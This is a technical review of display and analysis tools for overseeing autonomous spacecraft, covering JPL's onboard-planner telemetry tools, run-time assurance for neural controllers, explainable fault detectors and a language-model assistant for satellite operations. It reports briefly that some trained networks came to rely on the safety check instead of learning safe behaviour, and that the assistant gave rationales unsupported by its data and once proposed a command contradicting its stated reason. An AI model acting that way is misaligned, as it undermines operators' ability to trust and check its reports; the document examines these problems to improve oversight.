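A results screen groups the simulations into clusters of similar outcomes and lists them from most to least likely. One cluster might contain every run in which the spacecraft photographed the plume but missed part of the map. The screen also overlays the timelines to show the possible range of battery charge or storage. When somebody adds a goal, arrows show which outcomes became more or less likely, and another screen estimates the effect on the whole mission. The team adjusts its goals and reruns the simulations until it accepts the range of outcomes.

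### Comparing telemetry with the simulations

After the flyby, operators open a screen that resembles a conventional telemetry display, with channels plotted over time and a list of event records. The main addition is the predicted outcomes, which operators first narrow down to the cluster that most closely matches what happened on board. *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a spacecraft that has detected an event of scientific interest. Operators can then hide simulations without a detection. If the planner decided to make follow-up observations, they can also hide simulations without any.

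In the battery example, an operator would compare the 60% reading with the plume simulations and find nothing wrong, while a 50% reading would still stand out.

The display should make one limitation of this filtering clear. When operators select only simulations in which the planner made a certain decision, a good match with telemetry shows that the rest of the spacecraft behaved as expected after that decision, but not that the decision was right. If the planner wrongly skipped a target, telemetry may still closely match the simulations in which it skipped that target. To judge the decision itself, an operator has to filter by the conditions the planner faced, such as the plume and the battery charge, and see what it usually did in those conditions.

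The screen can also hide every event record that the simulations predicted, leaving only the unexpected ones. This view also shows predicted events that never happened, which are easy to miss because the satellite sends no message about them. If the camera switches off after the last picture in every simulation in the cluster, a missing switch-off record deserves attention even if all measurements are within limits.

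If an event is still puzzling, operators can open the Behavior Performance Analysis tool. It shows the task network again, with the activities the spacecraft carried out beside the predictions. It also lists messages about onboard decisions and, where available, previews of the images those decisions were based on. An operator who wants to know why part of the map is missing could trace the gap to a higher-priority plume task, then to the detection that triggered the task, and finally to the image in which the software found the plume.

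### Inferring what the spacecraft never sent

Parts of that chain are often missing because engineering and scientific data must share limited downlink time, and sending the spacecraft's full state every time it makes a new plan may be impossible. Castano and colleagues therefore designed an inference engine that estimates missing values from the telemetry that did arrive and from models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its software.

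The engine uses a factor graph, a network that connects unknown quantities through the relationships expected to hold between them. For a magnetic field, the unknowns are its strength at successive moments. One relationship limits how quickly the field should change, and another ties each value to the sensor reading. The engine searches for the values that fit these relationships with the least total error. If a reading suddenly jumps, the engine tests whether the field really changed or the sensor was faulty. To test for a fault, it leaves that reading out. It treats the explanation with less error as more likely.

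The study applies the same method when the spacecraft reports no plume. There may have been no plume, the detection threshold may have been too high, or the sensor may have been set up wrongly. Sending down every image would usually take too much bandwidth, so the engine combines detection results from many observations with the expected frequency of plumes and the detector's known error rates.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose scientists expect 30% of the sites they observe to have an active plume, and a working detector finds 90% of plumes and never raises a false alarm. The chance of no detection at one site is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a bad threshold and a 1% chance of a faulty sensor, and that either would prevent all detections. After n sites without a detection, the probability of a fault is:

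0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.73ⁿ)

The right-hand column repeats the calculation for scientists who expect plumes at only 5% of sites.

| Sites observed without a detection | Probability of a fault, if plumes are expected at 30% of sites | Probability of a fault, if plumes are expected at 5% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 32% | 3.1% |
| 20 | 92% | 4.9% |

One missed detection is weak evidence whether plumes are assumed to be common or rare. After twenty, the same telemetry suggests a broken detector if plumes are assumed to be common, and a quiet moon if they are assumed to be rare. Nobody has measured how common plumes are at these sites, which is partly why the spacecraft is going there. An operator who saw only "92% probability of detector fault", without the assumption behind it, might change the threshold on a working detector.

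Operators also can't tell from the missed detections whether the threshold is bad or the sensor is faulty, since either would result in no detections. After twenty sites, each explanation would have a probability of about 46%. Operators would need other evidence to distinguish them, such as a record of the threshold in use or a single image of a place where a plume is known to be active.

The engine also needs a model of the planner. Castano and colleagues use a diagram that links goals to actions, which suits planners that work explicitly towards goals better than those built on rules of thumb. For the latter, ground computers can run a copy of the onboard code, which reproduces the decisions more faithfully but explains them less clearly. Planners that use neural networks need other kinds of display.

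### The plume, the camera reset and six participants

The user test began with telemetry from an earlier flyby that showed an unexpected plume. Participants wanted to photograph it again, but this conflicted with observations already in the plan, and the plume might have stopped by the time the spacecraft returned. With guidance from the researchers, they wrote a conditional goal to photograph the plume only if the onboard software found it still active.

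The spacecraft found it and photographed it. Then the researchers introduced a camera reset. The spacecraft photographed only the lower-priority feature from the original plan. Participants had to work out whether the planner had behaved properly.

A hypothetical timeline shows how such a result could be correct. Suppose the spacecraft photographs the plume from minute 10 to minute 18. The more important feature is visible from minute 20 to minute 30 and the less important one from minute 35 to minute 50, and each takes eight minutes to photograph. The camera resets at minute 19 and recovers at minute 27. Only three minutes remain to photograph the more important feature, so the planner skips it and photographs the other.

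An operator who saw only the priorities and the finished pictures would probably conclude that the planner had ignored the ranking. With the reset record and the observation times, the operator can understand the choice and also recognise a real error. If the camera had recovered at minute 21, the nine minutes left would have been enough for the important feature, and the operator would have to look for another reason.

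Two of the six participants, an investigation scientist and an autonomy engineer, belonged to the project team and already knew the scenario. The other four came from JPL flight projects: a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. Over three days, the participants chose goals, examined the full simulations, approved a plan and analysed the telemetry. They played operations roles, discussed the tools as they worked and wrote comments in a journal. The screens were click-through mock-ups that a facilitator operated at the participants' request. The researchers transcribed the sessions and grouped similar observations into themes.

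Participants generally completed the tasks, but they did not always get important information early enough. They saw rough predictions first, and full predictions from 10,000 simulated scenarios came later. The scientists initially believed the spacecraft could not make all three observations they wanted, but the full simulations showed a 2% chance that it could. One scientist said that without this information, a team might spend a month choosing between observations, with "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing".

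Castano and colleagues concluded that operators should see more simulation results at the start. This seems sensible, although a 2% chance is no reason to stop ranking the observations, and showing it early could start arguments. The figure also looks more certain than it is. With 10,000 random runs, chance variation would move a result of 2% by only about 0.3 percentage points either way, but this range doesn't account for wrong assumptions in the team's model. If plumes last half as long as the scientists assumed, the real probability could be very different, and more runs would not reveal the error.

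Another disagreement arose when a scientist accepted a new observation that depended on onboard autonomy. The likelihood of the scientist's own observation fell from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that this compromised the observation, and the group discussed ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. The scientist would have pushed harder if the original targets had been very important and the spacecraft could not photograph them again. A display that shows the 70% should therefore also show whether the spacecraft will have another chance to photograph the targets.

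Some scientists also found it somewhat arbitrary to set priorities using models of little-known places. "Such is planning," the mission planner replied. The autonomy engineer thought the team could improve the models as the mission went on. To do that, operators would need to see past results alongside predictions. Participants suggested this feature, and the researchers planned to add it. A single flyby can't confirm or refute a 70% forecast, but after many flybys a team could check whether goals with that forecast succeeded about 70% of the time.

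Participants used the timeline much more than the task-network graph. The autonomy engineer did nearly all the analysis with the timeline, the warnings and the resource plots, but this engineer belonged to the project team and was working on a simple plan. Castano and colleagues expect operators to need the graph as well when plans are complicated. They also expect such plans to produce 20 or more clusters, which operators would find harder to compare.

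A spacecraft engineer suggested another use for the clusters. If records of the planner's choices had not yet arrived, operators could search the predicted outcomes for one that matched the telemetry and get an early idea of what the planner had done. The engineer expected to learn "the real answer" once the missing data came down. Operators would need to distinguish this early guess from the later answer, because several clusters may fit incomplete telemetry.

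A mock-up study is a good way to find missing information and confusing steps before anyone spends money building the software. Having a facilitator operate the screens helped, because participants had to say aloud what they wanted to see. But it also means the study can't show how quickly an operator would find that information alone. The study didn't compare the new screens with a conventional display, so it also can't show how much they improved participants' understanding.

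The test also could not show whether the displays help people catch bad decisions, because a camera reset, not a planner error, caused the surprising result. Someone who accepted every onboard decision would have reached the right conclusion. A test would have to include wrong decisions as well as strange but correct ones to distinguish calibrated trust from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it.

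### Later tools and tests

JPL then ran a larger, harder and more realistic test, with eight scientists and operators, two simulated Triton flybys and two full sessions of telemetry analysis. Competing goals made some of the planner's choices hard to understand, and participants had several faults to investigate. JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2022) says that the tools supported the necessary tasks and helped users gain trust in the autonomy. However, the summary gives no error rates or times, and more trust is an improvement only if the software is trustworthy.

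The 2023 paper by Castano and colleagues presents new versions of the telemetry displays. The Plan Reconstruction tool, an interactive browser prototype, shows what the planner scheduled and what the spacecraft then carried out. Operators can overlay the simulations that best match those activities and compare the resources the planner expected with those the spacecraft had. A separate Power Analysis tool relates battery and power readings to the activities on board. It is meant for power engineers, who need to know that the camera ran for an extra hour but don't need to understand every decision about plumes. The paper proposes similar tools for temperature and data storage.

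JPL's 2023 findings support this division. Once operators had reconstructed the sequence of activities, onboard autonomy did not directly affect much of the remaining analysis. The team also found that "why" meant different things to people in different roles. A scientist who asks why a target is missing may want to know which goal replaced it, while an autonomy engineer may want to know which constraint ruled it out. Another new display, the Downlink Inspector, is more useful for the engineer's question. It shows each task's priority, the order in which the planner scheduled the tasks and when each could have run. In the camera-reset example, it would show that only three minutes remained for the more important feature.

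Operators still had to judge by eye whether telemetry was in family. Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano (2024), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft: Downlink Analysis of Onboard Decisions and Execution Anomalies*, proposed a numerical similarity score, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for a close match. It uses dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that stretches or compresses one time series to line it up with another, so a task that starts a little late can still match its prediction. One score compares tasks and another compares spacecraft states, such as resource levels. The method then averages the two scores for simulations that rank highly on both.

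The researchers tested the method on a simulated hour of activity with ten tasks and five measured states. They compared 150 predictions with a run that should have matched and one that should not:

| Simulated run | Average task score | Average state score |
|---|---|---|
| In family | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Out of family | 0.0014 | 0.13 |

The separation is very clear, but the test was easy because the researchers made all 150 predictions by adding bias and noise to a single base run. The test shows that the method can recognise variations on one course, but not how well it works when several very different courses are all acceptable. Two runs are also too few to estimate how often the method would raise false alarms or miss faults.

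The 2024 method also does not yet lower the score when a task succeeds but its results are useless to scientists. In an example from the same paper, a vibrating spacecraft takes three blurred pictures, and the task counts as a success because the camera carried out its commands.

Some of the planning tools have moved beyond design studies. According to JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023), the team behind CADRE, a project to send small cooperating rovers to the Moon, adopted the Task Network tool for strategic planning. JPL reports that modelling became drastically faster and that people without expertise in automated planning could take part, but it describes these results as qualitative. The results concern preparing goals and do not show that operators understood decisions in flight.

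JPL also planned in 2023 to use the telemetry tools with CADRE, with another field robot and on a test system, all in 2024. In *Advanced Multi-Mission Operations Systems*, Milano, a designer, describes more than 30 interviews across at least ten missions about how ground software should check what an autonomous spacecraft did. That work produced a proposed architecture but no flight evaluation. The JPL studies also include no measurements of operators using these displays to review an autonomous satellite in orbit.

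### When the ground model is wrong

These tools can give clear, detailed explanations that are wrong. The 2024 score depends on the assumption that the ground simulations adequately represent what might happen. If Triton has a kind of plume that the simulations left out, a spacecraft that responds to it sensibly may look out of family. Operators might then suspect a fault in the very situation that onboard autonomy was meant to handle.

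An error in the model can also make a bad decision look normal. Suppose the planner assumes that a photograph takes five minutes when it takes eight, and the ground simulations use the same figure. The simulations will produce the same overcrowded schedule, so comparing plans won't expose the mistake. Operators can see it only when telemetry shows the photographs overrunning.

JPL deliberately reuses the planner's models on the ground because the team found that new models were hard to build and made operators less likely to adopt a tool. Its Plan Reconstruction tool therefore fills gaps in resource data with a Kalman filter, a method that predicts the next value from a model and corrects it whenever a measurement arrives. Frequent measurements limit the errors caused by a poor model, but during a telemetry gap there are no measurements to correct the predictions.

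For example, a model might assume a heater draws 20 watts when it draws 30. After three hours without a battery reading on the ground, the estimate will be 30 watt-hours too high. The onboard planner has the actual battery reading and skips an observation to save energy. Operators would see plenty of energy in the ground estimate and could decide that the planner had made a mistake. If they ordered it to make that observation on the next flyby regardless of charge, they would create a real problem.

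Several models can also become inconsistent as engineers update them. Vaquero and colleagues made one engineer, the "modeling consistency lead", responsible for approving each change and making sure that the owners of related models update theirs. This reduces contradictions between displays, but the models can still all contain the same wrong heater value.

These displays would be more useful if they marked estimated values differently from measured ones and let operators change a doubtful assumption to see whether the explanation still holds. In the plume example, the probability of a fault falls from 92% to about 5% when the expected frequency of plumes changes, so the display should show next to the result that it depends on this frequency. Vaquero and colleagues already place raw measurements beside estimates and predictions, which lets operators spot some disagreements themselves.

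More telemetry about the decision would leave operators less to infer. The 2023 paper by Castano and colleagues proposes sending down compact snapshots of the planner's state. A snapshot could show that the planner had a low battery reading when it skipped an observation, so operators would not have to reconstruct the charge from a heater model. It could not show whether the reading was accurate, or whether a plume the software detected was real. To check a plume, operators could request the original image if the spacecraft still had it stored and the science team would give up other data to make room for it.

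## Prototype displays for neural controllers, fault detectors and language-model assistants

JPL's displays can explain an onboard planner because the planner stores its goals, priorities and constraints as separate items, which software can list on a screen. A neural network doesn't store its designers' goals this way. The designers express them as a score, called a reward, and training adjusts the network's many numerical weights to raise it. If the designers subtract points for burning fuel, the trained network will probably burn less, but engineers can't look up in the weights how much fuel counted when the satellite made a particular turn.

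Networks that steer spacecraft are small by the standards of modern AI. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical size of two to six hidden layers (the rows of calculations between input and output) with 32 to 512 nodes in each. A network at the top of both ranges has about 1.3 million weights in the connections between hidden layers alone. As with InnoCube's controller, rerunning such a network reproduces a decision but doesn't explain it.

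A mathematical proof can sometimes replace an explanation. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from STARS, a three-year programme at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. With researchers at Stanford, the STARS team proved that a neural network would eventually dock one simulated satellite with another from anywhere in a bounded region, and would never do so at an unsafe speed. But the satellites moved in only two dimensions, and current methods don't extend to much larger problems. For those, a display has to describe the network by its behaviour, showing what it is likely to do, what it did and which limits it ran into.

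### Choosing a controller and setting its limits

The STARS team designed an interface for a hypothetical mission in which satellites fly around another spacecraft to inspect it. Operators first enter preferences, such as saving time or fuel. The interface then shows several courses of action as predicted trajectories, each from a different algorithm, and operators either choose one or substitute their own plan.

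The team had hoped to let operators adjust the balance between goals during the mission, but the method was not mature enough. Operators instead choose among networks that engineers trained in advance, such as one that conserves fuel and one that is more aggressive. After that, they have few ways to direct specific actions. An operator who wants a little more speed halfway through an inspection has to switch networks or change the limits on the current one.

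Displays of predicted trajectories need to indicate uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can predict a flight exactly, because it isn't practical to know the satellite's starting state precisely enough. Ground tests are mainly useful for showing trends and the expected range of performance. A band of simulated runs would show this range better than a single line, as with JPL's predicted outcomes.

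During the inspection, the interface should help operators understand what the controller commanded, why, and what it is likely to do next. The commands and likely next actions are easier to show, since a log can record the commands and a copy of the network can run ahead in simulation. To explain the controller's choices, the prototype relies largely on the safety limits. A settings window lists them as tiles, including separation from other spacecraft, speed, temperature, battery charge and the exposure of sensitive sensors to the Sun. Operators can drag the tiles into order of priority, switch limits on or off and change their values. A help card explains how each limit works, and a larger picture shows it in context.

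### How run-time assurance changes a command

Run-time assurance, a separate onboard check that replaces a controller's command when the command would break a safety limit, enforces these settings. It works in a continuous cycle:

1. The satellite estimates its state, such as its position, speed and battery charge.
2. The network proposes a command, u_des.
3. The check works out whether this command respects every active limit.
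4. If it does, the check passes it on unchanged. If not, the check finds the nearest command that does.
5. The satellite carries out the resulting command, u_act, and the cycle starts again.

For step 4, the main STARS method solves this problem:

u_act = the command u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every limit i

The first part measures how far a possible command u is from the one the network wanted. The second part rules out unsafe commands, given the satellite's state x. Each limit has a margin, h_i(x), which is positive inside the limit and zero at its edge. The barrier condition BC_i combines the margin with the speed at which a command would change it:

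BC_i(x, u) = rate of change of h_i under command u + α(h_i(x))

The function α is zero at the edge and increases with the margin. The margin is therefore allowed to shrink quickly while it is large, but not at all once it reaches zero.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a satellite must stay at least 50 metres from the spacecraft it is inspecting, and the only command is its closing speed. The margin is the distance minus 50 metres, and α is 0.01 per second times the margin, so the satellite may close at no more than 0.01 × (distance − 50) metres per second. The network outputs a closing speed of 1.5 metres per second throughout the approach.

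| Distance | Fastest safe closing speed | Network's command | Command the satellite carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 150 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 70 m | 0.2 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

The network never commanded the satellite to slow down, but a speed plot would show a careful approach, with the satellite slowing as it got closer. An operator can see this only if the display shows the network's commands, the commands the satellite carried out, and the times when they differed.

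The STARS team found a further reason to display interventions when it compared ways of using run-time assurance while training a network. If the reward did not penalise interventions, networks came to depend on the check to take over in risky states and did not learn the safe behaviour themselves. Such a network could have a perfect safety record because of the check, so the record alone would not justify loosening its limits.

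STARS includes a mock-up of a timeline that shows when and why the check intervened, in this case to keep a minimum distance from another spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues say the controllers could run at up to ten cycles a second, or 36,000 an hour. A useful timeline would therefore combine consecutive corrections into one episode and show its length, the limit involved and the largest change to a command. A weekly count of episodes would also help, because a rise from two to twenty might be the first sign that the satellite or its surroundings had changed.

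For limits that don't fit the formula, such as total fuel use, the team used a switching check, which hands control to a backup controller. Ordinary safe mode is a basic version of this, and InnoCube's Safety Cage also switches the network off. The display should show whether the system made a small correction or switched controllers, because a satellite usually continues its task after a correction but may have abandoned it after a switch. *AI for Autonomous Operation of Small Satellite Missions* (2026) describes a UK design that applies a similar idea to planning by having an onboard supervisor check the AI planner's solution.

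Run-time assurance can also change a person's commands. The STARS check works with any controller, and in a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person with a joystick supplied the unverified commands while the check kept a sensor from pointing into a forbidden zone. Operators in STARS can override the network with scripted commands. If the check filters those too, the spacecraft may receive a different command from the one the operator sent. Usually this would protect against mistakes, but if a faulty sensor made the other spacecraft seem closer than it was, the check could block a sensible command. The operator would need to see that the check had changed the override, and which limit to adjust.

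The check enforces only the limits that operators have switched on, and it uses the satellite's own estimate of its state, so something may be wrong even when the check doesn't intervene. It won't intervene if the network photographs the wrong side of the target from a safe distance.

The evidence for the interface is limited. The team designed it in discussion with members of the US Space Force, and the published screens are mock-ups. They also connected it to a laboratory where drones imitate satellite motion and used it to change networks and limits in real time, which shows that the parts work together. Hobbs and colleagues state that further research must establish whether the interface improves situation awareness or calibrated trust, and they planned a study with experienced spacecraft operators. The laboratory also had no gaps in contact like those between satellite passes, when operators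 of a real satellite might have to choose the right limits an hour or more before they mattered.

### A warning from inside the network

Run-time assurance reacts when a command is about to break a limit, but a neural controller's internal calculations might give an earlier warning. The 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues presents a watchdog called BetterNet, a statistical model that links activity inside the controller's network to its performance in simulation. BetterNet predicts performance and gives an outlier score that measures how much the current situation differs from the simulations.

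The researchers tested it on data from a flight in which a network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target, these goals conflicted. The network turned the sensor away, and at about 1,250 seconds the sensor moved more than 30 degrees from the target. BetterNet's prediction had begun to fall nearly six minutes earlier, at about 900 seconds.

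The warning was correct, but an operator could easily misread it. The network was putting the sensor's safety ahead of the observation, as its designers intended. If the display had shown only "performance falling", an operator might have overridden the network and pointed the sensor back towards the Sun. A better display would show that the satellite was likely to miss the target but was still expected to avoid the Sun. It would also help to show the outlier score, which stayed low throughout. A low score suggests that the situation is difficult but familiar, while a high score would mean that the prediction itself was doubtful.

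One successful case can't show how often the watchdog would raise false alarms or miss a failure.

### Explaining an alarm from a learned detector

Learned fault detectors, like neural controllers, are hard to explain. A common type is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress normal telemetry and then reproduce it. If it reproduces new telemetry badly, it raises an alarm. A limit alarm shows the operator which reading crossed its limit, but an autoencoder gives only an error score. Schefels, Balan and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Explainable Anomaly Detection for Satellite Telemetry* that such methods have shown promising results but don't offer intuitive explanations.

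Operators also need explanations because many alarms may be false. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, tested a detector on real telemetry from two European Space Agency missions. It needs no labelled examples of faults and can start work in a satellite's second month. It had an F0.5 score of about 0.70 on each mission. The score combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of anomalies that the detector finds, and gives more weight to precision:

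F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A detector could score 0.70 with a precision of 80% and a recall of 47%, or with a precision of 66% and a recall of 92%. The first detector would miss more than half of all anomalies, while the second would miss few but raise one false alarm for every two correct ones. Operators should interpret the absence of an alarm very differently for the two detectors, so they need to know both precision and recall.

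Researchers have proposed three main ways to explain an individual alarm. Suppose that the bearing of a reaction wheel, one of the spinning wheels that turn a satellite, is starting to wear, so the motor draws more current than usual at the same speed. An operator might see:

| Explanation | What the display might show (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| Responsible channels | Wheel 2 current and wheel 2 temperature, highlighted among 200 channels |
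| Similar past event | "Resembles 14 March, when the bearing was cold after an eclipse" |
| Change that would clear the alarm | "No alarm if the current had been 0.3 amps instead of 0.5 at this speed" |

Highlighted channels are probably the quickest to read, and they direct the operator to the right subsystem. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin tested LIME and SHAP, two common methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a model's output. They simulated wear in thrusters and reaction wheels, so they knew the true cause of each fault, and found that both methods could identify the relevant inputs accurately.

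An operator could easily mistake precise highlighting of the affected channels for a sign that an alarm is real. In one test by Kotowski and colleagues, on 11 channels from a single mission, a learned detector found every anomaly and correctly identified all the affected channels, but fewer than one in a thousand of its detections were real anomalies.

Highlighting also shows where the telemetry is unusual without showing what is unusual about it. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) gives an example from image recognition, in which a detector had learned to treat both red digits and the digit one as normal. For other digits, highlighting marked only the parts whose shape differed from a one. Altered images that the detector would accept were more informative, because they showed that turning the digit red would also have made it normal. An equivalent display for the wheel would show that the current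 was too high for the speed, although neither value was unusual by itself.

Past events can suggest causes that the numbers alone don't show. If engineers traced the March event to a cold bearing, the operator can immediately test that explanation by checking whether the satellite has just left the Earth's shadow. But different faults can look alike. A worn bearing may resemble a cold one for weeks, and each reassuring comparison would delay the discovery of the wear. A new satellite also has few past events to compare. A detector that starts in the second month has only one month of events, unless the operators can use records from a similar satellite.

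The third method produces a counterfactual explanation, which shows what the data should have looked like. *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) applied it to industrial signals. In one case, two signals that normally moved together had diverged, and the explanation showed how the flat one should have moved. An engineer with some knowledge of the machine could conclude that a sensor had broken. *AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) generates a complete "repaired" version of the data, which an operator could lay over the real telemetry.

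*PUPAE* (2024) combines a past event with a counterfactual, in explanations of the form "this looks like Monday 4 December if we remove the spike at the beginning". These give the operator a familiar reference and the one relevant difference from it. They seem well suited to satellites, which repeat similar patterns on every orbit.

Counterfactuals can mislead operators in two ways. *One Explanation to Rule them All* (2022), which tested them on a sensor network, warns that the smallest change that clears an alarm may exploit a quirk of the model and involve a sensor unrelated to the fault. It proposes looking for one change that clears the alarm in several models at once. Operators may also mistake a change that would clear the alarm for a repair. For example, lowering the wheel's current to 0.3 amps would clear the alarm but leave the bearing worn.

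None of these methods by itself separates a cause from its consequences. If a solar panel fails, the battery voltage drops and then a heater switches off, so all three may appear in the explanation. *Explaining Satellite Anomalies*, a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), uses algorithms that search telemetry for causal links between channels. A display could use these links to list the panel first and the heater last.

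When a fault detector runs on the satellite, its explanations have to fit into the downlink. *Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection*, a thesis from Delft, develops explainable temperature alerts for small satellites that produce more telemetry than they can continuously send down. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) study explainable onboard fault detection for attitude and orbit control in *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*. A list of channel names needs only a few bytes, but to compare an alarm with past events, operators need at least the stretch of telemetry that triggered it.

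A limited search found no test from 2025 or 2026 in which flight controllers used any of these explanations to judge satellite alarms. The comparison above is therefore based mostly on how the methods work and on results from other fields.

### A solar-array fault and a language-model assistant

A language-model assistant goes further than a detector, because it can offer a diagnosis in ordinary sentences and suggest a command. Campanelli and Hiebl (2025), in *Conceptual Use and Architecture of LLM-Agents in Satellite Operations*, describe a prototype that they presented at the SpaceOps conference. They connected a language model on a local computer to a NASA satellite simulator and to ordinary ground-control software. The assistant can read current telemetry and search a small library of procedures and command descriptions. It runs through a simulated fault as follows:

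1. Fault: a person reduces one solar panel to 50% of its normal efficiency.
2. Detection: monitoring software finds a battery voltage of 23.5 volts, below the threshold of 24.0, and posts an alert.
3. Diagnosis: the operator asks the assistant to diagnose the problem. It finds that the solar array is producing only 18 volts in sunlight and searches the library. It reports that the satellite is generating too little power, possibly because a panel has degraded, and recommends switching off non-essential equipment.
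4. Proposal: the operator asks for a procedure. The assistant finds the relevant command and displays it with its arguments and a reason.
5. Approval: the operator clicks "Confirm". A "Reject" button is next to it.
6. Command: the assistant sends the command to turn off switch 3 through the ground software.
7. Check: telemetry shows that the switch is off and that the battery voltage is falling more slowly or has levelled off.

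Detection uses fixed rules and does not involve the language model. Step 7 is essential because the success message in step 6 shows only that the ground software accepted the command. Telemetry has to confirm that the satellite carried it out.

Approval is mandatory under the assistant's standing instructions, but an instruction alone would be weak protection because a language model may not follow it. A stronger design would have the ground software reject any command without a recorded approval for that exact command, including its arguments. The prototype also does not account for passes, and Campanelli and Hiebl list this as future work. A real confirmation screen would need to show how much time was left in the review window.

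Campanelli and Hiebl mention that the European Space Agency has deployed a similar assistant to help flight controllers investigate anomalies. *Toward Trainable AI Agents for Satellite Operations* presents COMET, an advisory-only tool for universities and other small operators. COMET pairs an autoencoder with a language model that explains each alarm using the mission's documents and records. Its developers chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer faults, and in a test on simulated telemetry it found most of the labelled anomalies.

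In April 2026, The Aerospace Corporation announced a proof of concept with Google Public Sector in *Aerospace and Google Public Sector Collaborate to Modernize Satellite Anomaly Resolution* (2026). The tool is for engineers of large constellations, who often have to switch between separate screens for the satellite's health, its payload and the ground network. It combines these data, detects unusual behaviour and suggests possible root causes. The announcement's example is a momentum wheel that oscillates only when a certain payload is running. This might never trigger a limit alarm, but the pattern doesn't prove that the payload is the cause. The wheel and payload might depend on the same power supply, or the satellite might always run the payload during the same kind of turn. Engineers could test this by running the payload at another time.

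*Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes the tool as an early demonstration and says operators remain responsible for judging its recommendations. The Aerospace Corporation calls the tool a "force multiplier" and says engineers now spend critical minutes matching data by hand, but it doesn't report how much time the tool saves.

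The published accounts of these tools show that Campanelli and Hiebl's assistant can get from an alert to a valid command and that COMET can attach an explanation to an alarm, but not whether operators do better with them. Campanelli and Hiebl leave measures of diagnostic accuracy, response time and the quality of human interaction to future work. As with JPL's displays, a convincing test would have to include cases in which the software is wrong. A team could give operators the same faults with and without the assistant, and count both the correct diagnoses and the bad commands that operators approve. Experiments on other kinds of automated advice have done this.

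### When the rationale is not the reason

The main objection to language-model assistants is that their explanations, however fluent, may not reflect the evidence or process behind their recommendations, because the model generates an explanation as it does any other text, one likely word at a time. A planner's log can be incomplete, but it records constraints that the planner actually used.

Campanelli and Hiebl's paper contains two unintended examples of the problem. In the reasoning printed for the solar-array fault, the assistant attributes the low voltage to "recently simulated panel degradation". The telemetry it had fetched showed low voltages, but not that anyone had simulated a fault. The printed reasoning may only be an illustration, or the assistant may have had information from elsewhere. Either way, the answer for the operator mentions only the voltages, so the operator would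 believe the diagnosis was based on them alone.

In the other example, a sample confirmation request, the stated reason is to shed a non-essential load, but the command sets a switch to 1. In the solar-array scenario, 0 means off, so this command would presumably turn the equipment on and drain the battery faster. An operator who read only the reason would approve it. The confirmation screen should therefore use the command database, not the language model, to translate the command into plain words, so that the operator sees "turn ON switch 0" beside "shed non-essential load".

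Developers can reply that operators can check the rationale themselves if every claim in it links to its source. COMET's developers say that each of its outputs can be traced to the telemetry and documents behind it. In the solar-array case, a link on "18 volts in sunlight" could open the voltage plot, and one on "recommend load shedding" could open the relevant paragraph of the procedure. These links would expose invented readings and misquoted procedures.

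Links are less useful for finding what the assistant left out. A diagnosis of panel damage could cite two accurate readings and a genuine procedure and still be wrong, because the array voltage could also be low if the satellite is pointing the panels away from the Sun or the voltage sensor is faulty. The operator could more easily notice the error if the display also listed these other explanations and the measurement that would distinguish them, such as the angle between the panels and the Sun.

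A link to the evidence an assistant cites does not show that the assistant used it. Developers can test whether it did by changing one input at a time in a simulator. If they restore the array voltage to normal, leave the battery low and still get a diagnosis of panel damage, the array voltage had little influence on the diagnosis, even if the assistant's rationale cites it. They would need to repeat each test because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

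An operator approving a single command mainly needs to know whether the evidence justifies it, and good links can show that even if the assistant arrived at the advice in some other way. But a team deciding whether to let the assistant send such commands without approval has to predict how it will behave with faults it hasn't seen, so the team needs to know what its recommendations actually depend on.

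## Experiments on satellite displays and on checking automated recommendations

Buchner's doctoral thesis reports three experiments that researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran with volunteers. Two compared displays for watching or directing a satellite. JPL's user tests did not compare its new displays with conventional ones. In the other experiment, people checked the work of an automated system that was wrong about a quarter of the time. The developers of satellite assistants have not shown whether operators notice bad advice.

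### Watching a close approach on three displays

In the monitoring study, 33 people watched a simulated servicing satellite fly close to another satellite. They could not intervene. Buchner randomly assigned 11 people to each of three displays:

- A conventional display, with text and flat graphs of the satellites' relative orbits.
- A 3D screen, with the same text around a three-dimensional view on an ordinary monitor.
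- Virtual reality, with the same 3D view in a headset. Some values stayed in a fixed panel, while others were attached to the satellites and moved with them.

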